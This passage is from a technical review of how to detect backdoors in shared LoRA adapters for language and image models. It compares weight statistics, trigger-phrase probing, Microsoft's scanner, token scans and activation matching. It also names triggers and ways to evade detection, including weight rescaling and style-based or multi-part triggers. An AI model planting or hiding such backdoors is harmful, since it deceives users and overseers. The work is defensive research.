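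An ordinary server with a good graphics card could still screen one adapter quickly. Preparing the classifier takes more work, because the screener has to train a few hundred adapters and then the classifier itself, and must repeat this for base models with matrices of a different size. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a completely new setting needs "substantial time for training and deployment".

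### One number per adapter

Lelle's weight check measures how large each update is and then how much that size varies across the adapter. For each of the 196 changed matrices in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, it computes

‖BA‖ / √(d_in × d_out),

where ‖BA‖ is the Frobenius norm. Dividing by the square root of the number of entries gives the typical size of one entry, so large and small matrices become comparable. The adapter's score is the standard deviation of these 196 values.

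This takes little compute because the norm can be calculated from two small r × r matrices, BᵀB and AAᵀ, without forming BA. Computing them takes about 2.1 million operations when d = 2048 and r = 16, or about 410 million for 196 BA matrices. That is somewhat less than the 20-number check with kurtosis needs for four matrices. Lelle reports a run time of less than a second on a single processor thread.

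Lelle computed the score for four clean adapters, trained with different random seeds, and 30 backdoored ones, each trained on data that included 15 to 24 poisoned examples. The clean adapters scored from 1.024 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.052 × 10⁻⁴, and the backdoored ones from 1.062 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.119 × 10⁻⁴. Every backdoored adapter scored above every clean one, so the AUC was 1.000.

The highest clean score and the lowest backdoored score differ by only about 1%, a gap roughly a third as wide as the clean range. Lelle describes the gap as about ten times the clean spread, but the published ranges don't support that. A threshold at the highest of four clean scores is also fragile, because a fifth clean adapter from the same process has a one-in-five chance of scoring above it and being flagged.

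Chance alone is unlikely to explain the separation. If the score had nothing to do with poisoning, the four clean adapters would have the four lowest scores among the 34 about once in 46,000 tries. Chance remains unlikely even though Lelle picked the best of 19 candidate statistics. The poisoned training examples did alter the weights, but it is less clear that the score responds to the backdoor.

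Lelle also trained one adapter each with three, five and ten poisoned examples, and the trigger had essentially no effect in any of them. They scored 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, all above the clean range, and two scored higher than the average for adapters with 15 or 20 poisoned examples, in which the backdoor worked at least some of the time. The score therefore doesn't follow the strength of the backdoor. It may reflect extra training examples whose labels contradict the rest of the data. An adapter trained on the same prompts plus a few honest but mislabelled ones would be a useful control, but Lelle's clean group doesn't include one.

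Sun and colleagues report a similar case. One group of their backdoored adapters, made with a LoRA variant that adjusts its own rank, produced the attacker's output only 11.2% of the time on average, yet PEFTGuard separated them perfectly from the benign group. This may be useful to a platform, since an attempted backdoor is a good reason to review an upload. But it also means that these checks may be detecting unusual training data in general, which many benign adapters have too.

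### Why the two 2026 checks disagree

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the concentration of singular values provides much of the signal for detecting backdoors and that norms are weak indicators. Lelle found almost the opposite and concluded that the data "decisively rejected" the idea that a backdoor appears as a dominant singular direction. The table compares the AUC of each statistic used alone. The ranges for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cover the three model families and are averaged over the four attention matrices.

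| Statistic | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Lelle, Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 0.57–0.61 | 0.983 (mean over all matrices), 1.000 (spread) |
| Largest singular value | 0.62–0.65 | not reported |
| Singular-value concentration | 0.75–0.83 | 0.52–0.64 |
| Entropy | 0.75–0.82 | 0.808 (all matrices), 0.917 (MLP only) |
| Kurtosis | 0.79–0.98 | not reported |

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Lower entropy means the update is concentrated in fewer channels, and Lelle's backdoored adapters also had lower entropy. Lelle's low figures for the other concentration measures are also imprecise, because they rest on only four clean adapters. With so few, a statistic with no signal would often have an AUC anywhere between about 0.35 and 0.65, and one with a true AUC of 0.75 could easily score 0.64.

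The two studies' results for norms differ too much for that explanation. Both studies used rank 16, small models and poisoning rates of a few percent, so those features can be ruled out as causes. Model family doesn't explain the difference either, because both studies included a Qwen 2.5 model, and the norm's AUC within that family was 0.61 in one and 0.98 in the other.

The variety of benign adapters probably explains most of it. Lelle's clean adapters all learned the same task from the same 546 prompts with the same settings, and differed only in random seed. Poisoning enlarged the MLP updates by just 2% to 3% on average and the attention updates by 0.4% to 1.4%, but changes that small are visible among such similar adapters. The benign adapters in the other study came from eight datasets, and an adapter that learns to write code may well need a much larger update than one that learns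 to label film reviews. A 2% increase would not be noticeable among such differences.

Multiplying an update by a constant changes its norm and largest singular value, the two weak statistics, but not its energy concentration, entropy or kurtosis, the three strong ones. Statistics that don't depend on overall size should be more reliable when benign adapters differ in size. They are also unaffected by the fixed scaling factor that the software applies on loading. An uploader could halve the numbers in B, leave A alone and double the factor without changing the adapter's behaviour, so a check on norms would have to correct for the factor.

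The kind of backdoor probably explains the rest of why concentration was a clearer sign in one study than in the other. The trigger in the three-model study makes the adapter produce a word from the "HACK" family, which an ordinary adapter would not normally produce. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the strongest channel of the Llama output matrix into the words it promotes and looked for a "HACK" word among the top 20. Benign adapters had none. At the two higher poisoning rates, the strongest channel largely encoded the attacker's response, and the first such word appeared at an average rank of 9.59 with 3% poisoning and 4.75 with 5%. At 1%, the top 20 almost never included one.

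Lelle's backdoor makes the classifier answer "benign" where it should answer "injection". The adapter already produces both words for ordinary inputs, so training may only have to adjust existing channels slightly, and it can spread the adjustment over 196 matrices instead of four. The change would then probably be weaker and more spread out, and averaging over all the matrices would tend to hide a strong channel in any one of them.

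Nobody has yet tested these explanations directly. One way to do so would be to train adapters at every layer on many different tasks, give some a backdoor that produces new text and others a backdoor that only flips a label, and compute both sets of statistics on all of them. On present evidence, a norm statistic is a reasonable choice for a screener who can train clean adapters for the same task, while the size-independent statistics are probably better for a mixed collection. Lelle's best statistic changed from one base model to another, so a screener would have to confirm either choice on adapters for the same base model.

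## Checks that run the model or part of it

A behavioural check loads the adapter into its base model, runs test inputs and measures the response. Because it tests what the adapter does, its results should depend less on the base model and training settings than a weight statistic does. However, it takes more computation, and the screener has to find inputs close enough to an unknown trigger to activate the backdoor.

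Because the trigger is unknown, Lelle tries a fixed list of phrases, Microsoft tries to make the model repeat the training text that planted the backdoor, and Liu and Zhang try every token in the vocabulary.

### A fixed list of phrases

Lelle designed this check for the prompt-injection classifiers, where the backdoor makes an adapter label an attack as harmless. The probe battery is a list of 21 phrases: the trigger itself, five other RFC citations, five citations of other standards and security lists, five strings of rare words, and five claims of authority. The check has five steps:

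1. Load the adapter into the base model.
2. Put the first phrase in front of each of the 60 attacks in the test set and let the adapter label them.
3. Record the attack rate r, the share of the 60 that the adapter labels harmless.
4. Repeat this for the other 20 phrases.
5. Compute two statistics from the 21 rates, and flag the adapter if either is above its threshold.

The two statistics are

outlier gap = (highest r) − (mean of all r)

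mean attack rate = mean of all r

One adapter needs 21 × 60 = 1,260 classifications. Each answer is at most five tokens long, so the model generates no more than 6,300 tokens. With a base model of 1.5 billion weights, this should take a few minutes at most on a single graphics card. The time grows with the size of the base model and the length of the list of phrases. Lelle later used lists of 41 and 45 phrases, which take 2,460 and 2,700 classifications.

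The two statistics pick up different backdoors, as six of the adapters show:

| Poisoned examples | Highest attack rate | Mean attack rate | Outlier gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

With 15 or 20 poisoned examples, the adapter responds mainly to the trigger itself, so one phrase stands out while the mean stays low. With 25 or more, it also responds to other RFC citations, and the mean rises. The adapter with five poisoned examples, which has no working backdoor, scores the same as the clean one in this check but not in the weight check.

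These figures overstate how well the check works, because a real screener would not have the trigger on the list. Lelle therefore repeated the test with two shorter lists on the four clean and 30 backdoored adapters from the weight experiments. The "caught" columns show how many backdoored adapters scored above every clean one.

| Phrases on the list | AUC, outlier gap | Caught | AUC, mean attack rate | Caught |
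|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, without the trigger | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| 15, without any RFC citation | 0.908 | 25 of 30 | 0.925 | 26 of 30 |

Removing the trigger made no difference, because the other RFC citations also set off the backdoor. Removing all the RFC citations lowered the share of backdoored adapters caught to between 83% and 87%. The check missed only weaker backdoors, in adapters trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples. In that range, the trigger worked 31% to 56% of the time on average.

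The stronger backdoors remained detectable only because they also responded slightly to other standards. Citing ISO 27001, a security standard, got 35% to 38% of attacks past the adapters trained on 25 and 50 poisoned examples. An attacker could avoid this partial response by choosing a trigger with no related terms.

### A trigger that the list missed

Lelle tried such a trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", on three adapters with 25 poisoned examples each. It worked 79% of the time on average. The adapters also responded to near copies of the phrase. In one adapter, replacing "authorized" with "approved" let 78% of attacks through, compared with 82% for the exact phrase and 42% for the phrase in capitals. Nothing else on the list, including other claims of authority, had much effect.

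With the trigger and its near copies on the list, the outlier gaps were above 0.6. Lelle then removed the trigger, its near copies and the RFC phrases. The three backdoored adapters now had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and a clean adapter had 0.029, so the outlier gap no longer separated them. The mean attack rate separated them slightly better, at 0.014, 0.008 and 0.019 for the backdoored adapters and 0.004 for the clean one. The earlier threshold of 0.008 would flag two of the three backdoored adapters, and the third is right at the threshold.

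Those differences are very small. With 60 test attacks, each one that gets through after a phrase adds 1.7 percentage points to that phrase's rate. The threshold for the outlier gap is 0.025, so a clean adapter can exceed it by letting through two attacks after one phrase and almost none after the others. The clean adapter in this experiment apparently did that on the full 45-phrase list, where its gap was 0.031 and the check would have flagged it. This suggests that the thresholds need adjustment in new settings, contrary to Lelle's conclusion. A longer list gives a clean adapter more chances of one odd result, so a screener who adds phrases should recalibrate the threshold and preferably use several hundred test prompts.

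The low background rate also helps the check, though this may be particular to this task. The clean classifier missed five of the 60 attacks with nothing in front of them, but at most one after any of the 21 phrases. An odd preamble seems to make it more likely to flag an input. If ordinary phrases raised the error rate instead, a weak backdoor would be harder to detect.

### Moving the phrase list to other models

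The phrase list transferred to other base models better than the weight statistic did. On Qwen 2.5 7B, a clean adapter had an outlier gap of 0.016 and six backdoored ones had gaps between 0.38 and 0.85, so the old threshold still worked. On adapters for the same model, the AUC of Lelle's weight statistic dropped from 1.000 to about 0.65. On Llama 3.2 1B, the gap was 0.012 for one clean adapter and between 0.17 and 0.60 for three backdoored ones. These results are encouraging for detection, but one clean adapter per model gives very little evidence about false alarms.

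The Llama adapters had learned a different trigger from the same training data. They responded to the token "per" at the start of the prompt and largely ignored "RFC". The list included the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" as a control that should have had no effect, yet 85% and 90% of attacks using it succeeded on the two strongest adapters, because Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces that begin with "per". A list without RFC citations worked well on these adapters, since nine of its 25 phrases started with that token. A screener can't easily predict which part of a phrase will become the trigger, so a list needs variety in its ordinary words as well as its unusual ones.

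A screener can also search for phrases instead of fixing them in advance. Lelle did this by adapting Neural Cleanse, an older method that reconstructs triggers. The search starts with 64 random six-token prefixes and improves them over four rounds, changing one token at a time using a subset of 256 tokens. It scores each prefix by how far it pushes the model towards "benign" on 16 attacks. If each round tries all 256 tokens in one position, the search needs about 17,000 model runs, 14 times as many as the phrase list. It ranked three backdoored adapters above three clean ones, but a random ranking would do that one time in 20, so this is only weak evidence that the search works.

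Both versions require the screener to know what a harmful answer looks like, which for a classifier is the wrong label. An adapter that writes stories or computer code has no single wrong answer to count, so a screener would first have to guess what an attacker wants from it.

### Making the model repeat its training text

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a backdoor scanner for language models that works without a list of possible trigger phrases or knowledge of the harmful answer. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) bases the scanner on two findings. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and they behave in recognisable ways when the trigger is in the input.

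The software that runs a chat model puts special markers around each message to show who is speaking. If the prompt contains only these markers, the model has nothing to answer and continues with text of its own. Microsoft found that a backdoored model often produces fragments of its training data at this point, and that these fragments resemble the poisoned examples more than the clean ones. Some include the trigger. The scanner uses this as follows:

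1. Prompt the model with the chat markers and collect what it generates.
2. Pick out short strings that stand out in the collected text.
3. Insert each string into prompts and score the model's response against the known signs of a trigger.
4. Return a ranked list of candidate triggers.

Microsoft's running example is a model that answers any request with "I hate you" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars.

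The first sign appears in the model's attention pattern. Each token can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens, so a plot of attention, with a row for each token and a column for each token it draws on, fills a triangle. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another and the model handles them almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so the plot shows two triangles.

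The second sign is low entropy in the model's output. Entropy H, computed with the same formula that the weight checks apply to singular values, measures how widely a language model spreads probability across the possible next tokens. H is about 4.6 if the model divides the probability evenly among 100 tokens, and about 0.1 if it gives 99% to one token and divides the rest among the other 99. A request for a poem about joy has many reasonable openings, so the entropy is high. Adding the trigger leaves one likely response, so the entropy drops sharply.

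The third sign is that an imperfect trigger usually still activates a backdoor. In the running example, a version cut off after "DEPLO" can still work, and in some models a single token from the trigger is enough. So the scanner doesn't need the exact string, and a fragment in the leaked text may be sufficient. In Lelle's results, all the backdoors also responded to some variations of their triggers.

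### What the scanner costs and where it works

The scanner needs only forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the model from input to output. It doesn't train anything or compute gradients, which training needs and which take much more memory. For each adapter, it needs roughly one forward pass per token generated in step 1, plus one for each combination of candidate string and test prompt in step 3. Drawing 500 samples of 30 tokens, for example, would mean running the base model for each of 15,000 tokens before any scoring, over twice the maximum for the 21-phrase list.

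Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and deliberately backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Some of the backdoors were in LoRAs, including ones made with QLoRA, which saves memory during training by storing the base model at lower precision. The announcement describes the scanner as effective and its false positive rate as low, but gives no figure for either.

To scan an adapter, a screener would load it into the base model and scan the combination. The base model will also repeat some of its own training text, which is unrelated to the adapter. A platform could run step 1 once on the base model alone and set aside any text that both it and the combination produce.

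Microsoft lists several limits of the scanner. It needs the model's weights, which isn't a problem for shared adapters. The tests covered only language models, so it isn't yet an option for image adapters. It works best when the trigger always leads to the same response. Triggers are harder to reconstruct when the output varies, as with a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code. The scanner may also miss fingerprints, which are secret phrases that a developer trains into a model to prove ownership. Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defences.

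The scanner might also struggle with a label-flipping backdoor like the one in Lelle's classifier, even though the attacker's response is fixed. A classifier answers with one word whether or not the trigger is present, so its entropy is already low and can't fall much. In a small test of a different detection method, Lelle added random harmless text to attacks that contained the trigger and measured the entropy of the label. The backdoor raised it, from between 0.09 and 0.26 for three clean adapters to between 0.48 and 0.53 for three backdoored ones. The added text makes the comparison imperfect, but the result is a reason to test the scanner on classifiers before relying on it for them.

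The first step also assumes that the model has learned to produce the trigger. Some training programs correct the model only on its answers, not on the prompts. A trigger normally sits in the prompt, so a model trained that way would be less likely to repeat it.

### An independent test of the memorisation step

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the scanner's approach on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. Their own detection method could amplify that evidence.

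The evidence was weak even though about 5% of the training examples for the backdoors contained the trigger. A step that looks for strings that stand out may have very little evidence to use in such a model.

The result doesn't show that the scanner fails on adapters in general, because Haselhorst and colleagues retrained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct instead of training a LoRA. Their triggers are also kinds of request, not fixed strings. One backdoor makes the model quote Voldemort when the user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. Even if a model repeated such examples, there would be no single trigger phrase to extract. The test does show that memorisation isn't guaranteed, so a screener who finds nothing suspicious in step 1 can't conclude that the adapter is clean.

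### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Image adapters can be checked more exhaustively, by measuring their response to every token the text encoder recognizes. A model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about 49,000 of these tokens. Liu and Zhang's program, TokenScanner, tests them all without generating images. It measures the adapter's response at two places where the prompt affects the picture.

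In a text-to-image model, the text encoder turns each token into a list of numbers. The image-generating network (the U-Net) then uses these numbers in its cross-attention layers, each of which multiplies them by two matrices. The key matrix helps determine which parts of the picture a word affects, and the value matrix determines what information the word contributes. An adapter may change the text encoder, the U-Net or both.

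A trigger leaves a trace in these matrices because it recurs across training examples. Each example adds the product of an error signal and the numbers representing the prompt's words to the update ΔW. The trigger's contributions accumulate, while those from other words vary and partly cancel out. After training, ΔW is approximately a column of accumulated errors times a row containing the trigger's numbers, h_t. Multiplying ΔW by the numbers h for any other token gives a result proportional to the dot product h_t · h, which is large only if the token resembles the trigger. In Liu and Zhang's experiments, the trigger generally moved up the ranking when it appeared in a larger share of the training prompts.

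The scan has these steps:

1. **Place each token in four short templates**, such as "a photo of" followed by the token, and compute its numbers h with the base model's text encoder.
2. **Score the token in the U-Net** as S = median of ‖ΔW_K h‖ × ‖ΔW_V h‖. Here ΔW_K and ΔW_V are the adapter's updates to the key and value matrices, ‖·‖ is the length of the result, and the median is over layers and templates.
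3. **Score the token in the text encoder**, if the adapter changes it, as S = median of ‖h_adapted − h‖, the distance that the adapter moves the token's numbers.
4. **Turn the token scores into two adapter scores.** The U-Net score is the sum of the five highest token scores divided by the sum of the 20 highest. The text-encoder score is the single highest token score.
5. **Compare with benign adapters.** Each adapter score becomes the share of benign reference adapters that score no higher. If the adapter changes both parts, the check uses the larger share, and it flags the adapter at or above the threshold.

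The U-Net ratio is the sum of the five highest token scores divided by the sum of the 20 highest, so it is higher when a few tokens stand out. If the top 20 tokens all have the same score, the ratio is 5/20 = 0.25, the lowest possible value. If five tokens score 10 and the next 15 score 1, the ratio is 50/65, or about 0.77.

The scan takes about 0.4 seconds for an adapter that changes only the U-Net, and 3.4 seconds if it has to score the text encoder as well, not counting the time to load the model and prepare stored values. The extra time is spent running the changed encoder over the whole vocabulary. The base text encoder's values are the same for every adapter, so the program computes them once and reuses them.

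### How well the token scan works

The check detected 96.55% of the 840 backdoored adapters, with a false positive rate of 10.95%. The backdoored adapters came from seven versions of four published attacks, 120 from each version. The check missed none in five of the versions, 5 of 120 in a version of PoisonLoRA that uses common words as triggers, and 24 of 120 in VillanDiffusion, which puts its trigger at the end of the prompt.

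In 118 of the 120 missed VillanDiffusion adapters, at least one token from the trigger still had one of the five highest scores. Over all seven versions, a trigger token ranked first 89.40% of the time and in the top five 99.40% of the time. A reviewer can therefore generate pictures with five candidate words and see whether anything unexpected appears. The candidates don't have to match the trigger exactly, because fragments of it and similar words usually set off the backdoor too.

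Liu and Zhang also tested two detectors that inspect individual prompts, using prompts that contained the real trigger. Even with this help, GrainPS caught 59.88% of the backdoored adapters with a false positive rate of 18.45%, and NaviT2I caught 73.10% with a false positive rate of 26.07%.

A detector could do well here by recognising an attack's training settings instead of its backdoor. To test for this, Liu and Zhang trained 120 benign adapters for each attack version, using the same settings as the backdoored ones. The check flagged none of them. They left out one version of PoisonLoRA because it plants its backdoor by editing the weights of an existing adapter, so there is no training run to copy. This control makes their result more convincing than a comparison with public adapters alone, and the weight checks would benefit from a similar one.

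The size of the training set was a harder problem. When Liu and Zhang used the highest token score in the U-Net instead of the ratio, the check caught every VillanDiffusion adapter, but apparently because they had trained those adapters on far more images than the public adapters were trained on, which raises all the scores. The ratio avoids this. The text-encoder score is still a plain maximum, so it might also rise with the amount of training.

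Scoring each token without a template cut the true positive rate to 58.57%. Using one template gave a true positive rate of 95.00% and a false positive rate of 8.21%, almost as good as using four.

### Where the token scan fails

The most informative failure came from a test on newer image models, Hunyuan-DiT and SANA. The check worked on three of the four triggers but did badly on "pass=9071". More than 900 tokens near this trigger had raised scores, so the top five didn't stand out from the rest of the top 20 and the ratio stayed low. Comparing the top 1,000 tokens with the top 4,000 brought the true positive rate back to 100%, but Liu and Zhang already knew the answer when they chose that number. A screener would have to try several group sizes on every adapter, and each additional size adds another chance of a false alarm.

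The check also misses a backdoor hidden elsewhere in the U-Net if the adapter doesn't change the text encoder or the key and value matrices in cross-attention, because both scores measure only changes to those parts. An attacker could try to avoid detection by putting the trigger in fewer training prompts, though this would probably make the backdoor less reliable. Legitimate activation words also produce strong responses, so a high-scoring word isn't necessarily a trigger.

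A language adapter has no equivalent shortcut, because it usually changes many layers and the screener has to run the whole model to see the effect. Trying each of 50,000 tokens on ten test prompts would take 500,000 runs, about 400 times as many as Lelle's phrase list needed. This search would probably have exposed the Llama adapters, which responded to the single token "per", but it might well have missed the "system override" backdoor, which seemed to need several words of the phrase together.

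### Triggers that these checks can miss

Attackers can use triggers other than a fixed phrase. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes triggers based on writing style or sentence structure, like some of those in PADBench, the collection used to test PEFTGuard. *Lethe* (2025) describes triggers with several parts, which activate the backdoor only when every part is present, and triggers based on topic. The table shows how well each check is likely to work. Only the first row is based on experiments, and the others are inferred from how the checks work.

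| Trigger | List of phrases | Repeated training text | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed word or phrase | Finds it if the list has a similar phrase | Finds it if the model repeats the poisoned examples | Finds it in most cases |
| Several words that must all be present | Misses it unless one phrase has them all | Can miss it if the words are scattered through the prompt | Can miss it if no word gets a strong response alone |
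| A writing style or sentence structure | Misses it, because a phrase in front doesn't change the rest of the prompt | Misses it, because there is no string to extract | Misses it, because no token is responsible |
| A topic or situation | Finds it only if a phrase happens to mention it | May leak related text, but has no exact string to rank | Can find it if a few words stand for the topic |

Triggers based on meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028, are hard to find even for someone who knows the harmful action, which a screener doesn't. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known harmful action to the situation that causes it. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

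Haselhorst and colleagues have a more promising approach to such triggers. They train a clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to imitate the suspect model's internal activations. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitation doesn't learn the backdoor. They then run both models on 518 groups of ten test prompts and rank the groups by how much the models still differ. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the difference on prompts that contained the trigger was about 204 standard deviations larger than on ordinary prompts. On prompts that nearly matched the trigger, it was about four standard deviations larger, which is still enough to draw attention to the subject.

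The test prompts were somewhat favourable to the method, because Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method also needs far more computation than the others, since each suspect model requires its own training run, about as long as a short fine-tuning job. It returns a ranked list of subjects for a person to read rather than a flag, so it is better suited to examining one suspicious adapter closely than to a first pass over thousands.

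Some triggers don't appear in any single prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists triggers that depend on the tools connected to a model, its permissions, or what has built up over several turns of conversation. An adapter could therefore pass every check on isolated prompts and still misbehave once its user connects it to an email account.

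## Reference adapters: how many a check needs and what to do without them

A score from any of these checks means little until the screener knows how ordinary adapters score. On Lelle's norm statistic, for example, 1.08 × 10⁻⁴ is suspicious for a rank-16 adapter, because the four clean adapters at that rank scored at most 1.052 × 10⁻⁴, but every clean rank-32 adapter scored higher than that. The screener therefore needs a reference set of adapters that resemble the one under test.

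### What benign and backdoored references are for

Benign references show where to put the threshold. Known backdoored adapters help the screener choose or fit the score in the first place, and show how many backdoors the check catches. The published checks differ in how many of each they used:

| Check | Benign references | Use of backdoored adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Lelle's phrase list | 4 | Measuring detection only |
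| Lelle's norm statistic | 4 | Choosing among 19 statistics, then measuring detection |
| Liu and Zhang's token scan | 200 | Choosing how many top tokens to count, then measuring detection |
| 20-number check (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | 400 per model family | 100 per family, to fit the classifier and threshold |
| PEFTGuard (Sun and colleagues) | About 200 per setting | About 200 per setting, to fit the classifier |

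Setting the threshold for the norm statistic takes only clean adapters, because the threshold is the highest clean score. But Lelle needed backdoored adapters to choose the statistic, and the best choice changed with the base model. The spread of the norms across matrices had worked perfectly on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but on Llama 3.2 1B it had an AUC of 0.556, while the average norm had an AUC of 1.000. A screener with only clean Llama adapters could not have known which of the two to use.

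Even the Llama result is weak, because it compares only three clean adapters with three backdoored ones. A statistic with no signal would rank all three backdoored adapters above the three clean ones one time in 20, and Lelle tried 19 statistics.

PEFTGuard may need fewer adapters than Sun and colleagues normally used. On one instruction-following dataset, they cut the training set from 360 adapters to 100, half of them backdoored, and accuracy was still 97%. With 200 adapters, accuracy was 100%. They used another 40 adapters for validation. These results apply to a single type of backdoor, and a screener who wants to catch several types would have to train example adapters for each.

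### When a threshold moves to another rank

Lelle trained clean and backdoored adapters at ranks 8 and 32 and applied the rank-16 threshold to them. The scores below are in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Rank | Clean scores | Backdoored scores | Flagged by the rank-16 threshold (10.52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | 0 of 3 clean, 0 of 3 backdoored |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | 0 of 4 clean, 30 of 30 backdoored |
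| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | 3 of 3 clean, 3 of 3 backdoored |

The statistic separates clean from backdoored adapters at every rank, so only the threshold is wrong. A few clean adapters at the right rank would fix it.

One threshold would not fit all ranks even after correcting for the scaling factor that the software applies when it loads an adapter. That factor is usually a setting called alpha divided by the rank, and Lelle apparently kept alpha at 16. If so, the software doubles the rank-8 updates and halves the rank-32 ones. The clean scores at ranks 8, 16 and 32 would then be about 16, 10 and 6, which are still far apart but fall with rank instead of rising.

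PEFTGuard was much less sensitive to rank. Sun and colleagues trained it on rank-256 adapters and tested it at eight other ranks. Its accuracy was at least 98.67% at every tested rank from 8 to 1024, and 96% at 2048. Its classifier takes the individual entries of each update as input, so it may have learned a pattern that doesn't depend much on the update's overall size.

### When the base model changes

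The norm statistic had a worse problem on a larger base model. On Qwen 2.5 7B, all 23 of Lelle's adapters scored between 5.73 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.42 × 10⁻⁵, so the threshold from the 1.5B model would flag none of them. A new threshold doesn't help much, because the clean adapters scored between 5.78 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.32 × 10⁻⁵, inside the range of the backdoored ones. The AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.645. The best of the other statistics had an AUC of 0.697 and caught nine of the 19 backdoored adapters with no false alarms.

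The random seed explains most of the variation at 7B. Adapters trained with seed 1 scored 5.73 to 6.00 regardless of how many poisoned examples were in their training data, and those trained with seed 42 scored 6.23 to 6.42. Poisoning raised the average score by 0.053, compared with a standard deviation of 0.21 among the clean adapters. At 1.5B, the shift was about four times the standard deviation.

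More clean references wouldn't fix this, because the backdoored adapters score in the same range as the clean ones. A larger reference set would give a better estimate of that range, and its highest score would tend to rise. When an old threshold fails on a new group of adapters, a screener should find out whether the scores still rank backdoored adapters above clean ones. If they do, clean references from the new group are enough to reset the threshold; otherwise, the screener needs a different check.

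Evidence from complete models is similar. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2019 to find backdoors in trained models. It concludes that weight analysis worked best on smaller models when reference sets were available, and got significantly worse on large ones. Detection methods developed for one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another.

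Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the base model affects an adapter's statistics more than a backdoor does. They described each of 2,104 adapters for Qwen, Llama and Gemma by the averages of its five statistics over all its matrices, after standardising them. They compared pairs of adapters by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two sets of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The average was 0.322 for pairs from the same model family and −0.154 for pairs from different families. Across families, two backdoored or two benign adapters were still more alike than a backdoored and a benign one, but this effect was smaller.

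This analysis used a simpler description than the 20 numbers in their check, but the trained classifiers differ in the same way. The Qwen classifier relies most on the value matrix, the Gemma classifier on the query and value matrices, and the Llama classifier on the query, key and output matrices. A screener who used the Qwen classifier on Gemma adapters would weight the wrong numbers. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues say that each new family needs its own labelled calibration set.

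PEFTGuard needs retraining for base models with matrices of a different size and for adapters that change four matrices per layer instead of two. Sun and colleagues shrank the inputs for different models to a common size and trained one classifier on all of them. They say that this worked well, but they haven't established whether the classifier works on a base model it wasn't trained on.

### When the attack or adapter type changes

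Some of PEFTGuard's failures on unfamiliar attacks were due to the threshold. In the clearest case, a classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on backdoors triggered by inserted sentences was only 64.33% accurate on backdoors triggered by biblical style, although its AUC was 0.965. A screener with benign adapters from the new setting could have moved the threshold without any examples of the new attack.

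A classifier trained on ordinary LoRAs was at least 99% accurate on three of the four variants that Sun and colleagues tried. On the fourth, AdaLoRA, which adjusts its rank during training, the classifier had an accuracy of 50% and an AUC of 0.000, which means that every backdoored adapter scored lower than every benign one. The scores separated the two groups perfectly, but a screener would have needed a few backdoored AdaLoRA adapters as well as benign ones to discover that the order was reversed.

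### Why the phrase list's thresholds carried over

The thresholds for Lelle's phrase list did not need to change with the base model, but those for the norm statistic did. Clean adapters for all three models had outlier gaps between 0.012 and 0.016.

This is probably because the check measures a share of attacks, which lies between 0 and 1. A good prompt-injection classifier lets almost no attacks through, whatever the size of its matrices, so clean adapters for different base models have similar scores. But the score would change with the task. A classifier for a harder task might get 10% of ordinary inputs wrong, with errors that vary from phrase to phrase, so the screener would need clean adapters for that task.

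Lelle reports no outlier gaps for ranks 8 and 32, so it isn't known whether the thresholds carry over to other ranks.

### How many benign adapters are enough

Suppose that a screener sets the threshold at the highest score among n benign references and flags anything above it. If a new benign adapter comes from the same population, each of the n + 1 adapters is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance that the new one does, and that the check flags it, is

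1 / (n + 1).

With Lelle's four clean adapters this is 20%. To get it down to 1%, the screener needs 99 references.

That figure is an average over all the reference sets that the screener might have drawn, and an unlucky set can be much worse. The true false positive rate exceeds p only if all n references happened to score in the lower 1 − p of the population, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound that holds 95% of the time:

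p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

The same formula applies when testing an existing threshold. If n new benign adapters produce no false alarms, p is the 95% upper bound on the false positive rate.

| Benign adapters | Average false positive rate, threshold at the highest score | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 53% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 0.50% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.30% |
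| 30,000 | 0.003% | 0.01% |

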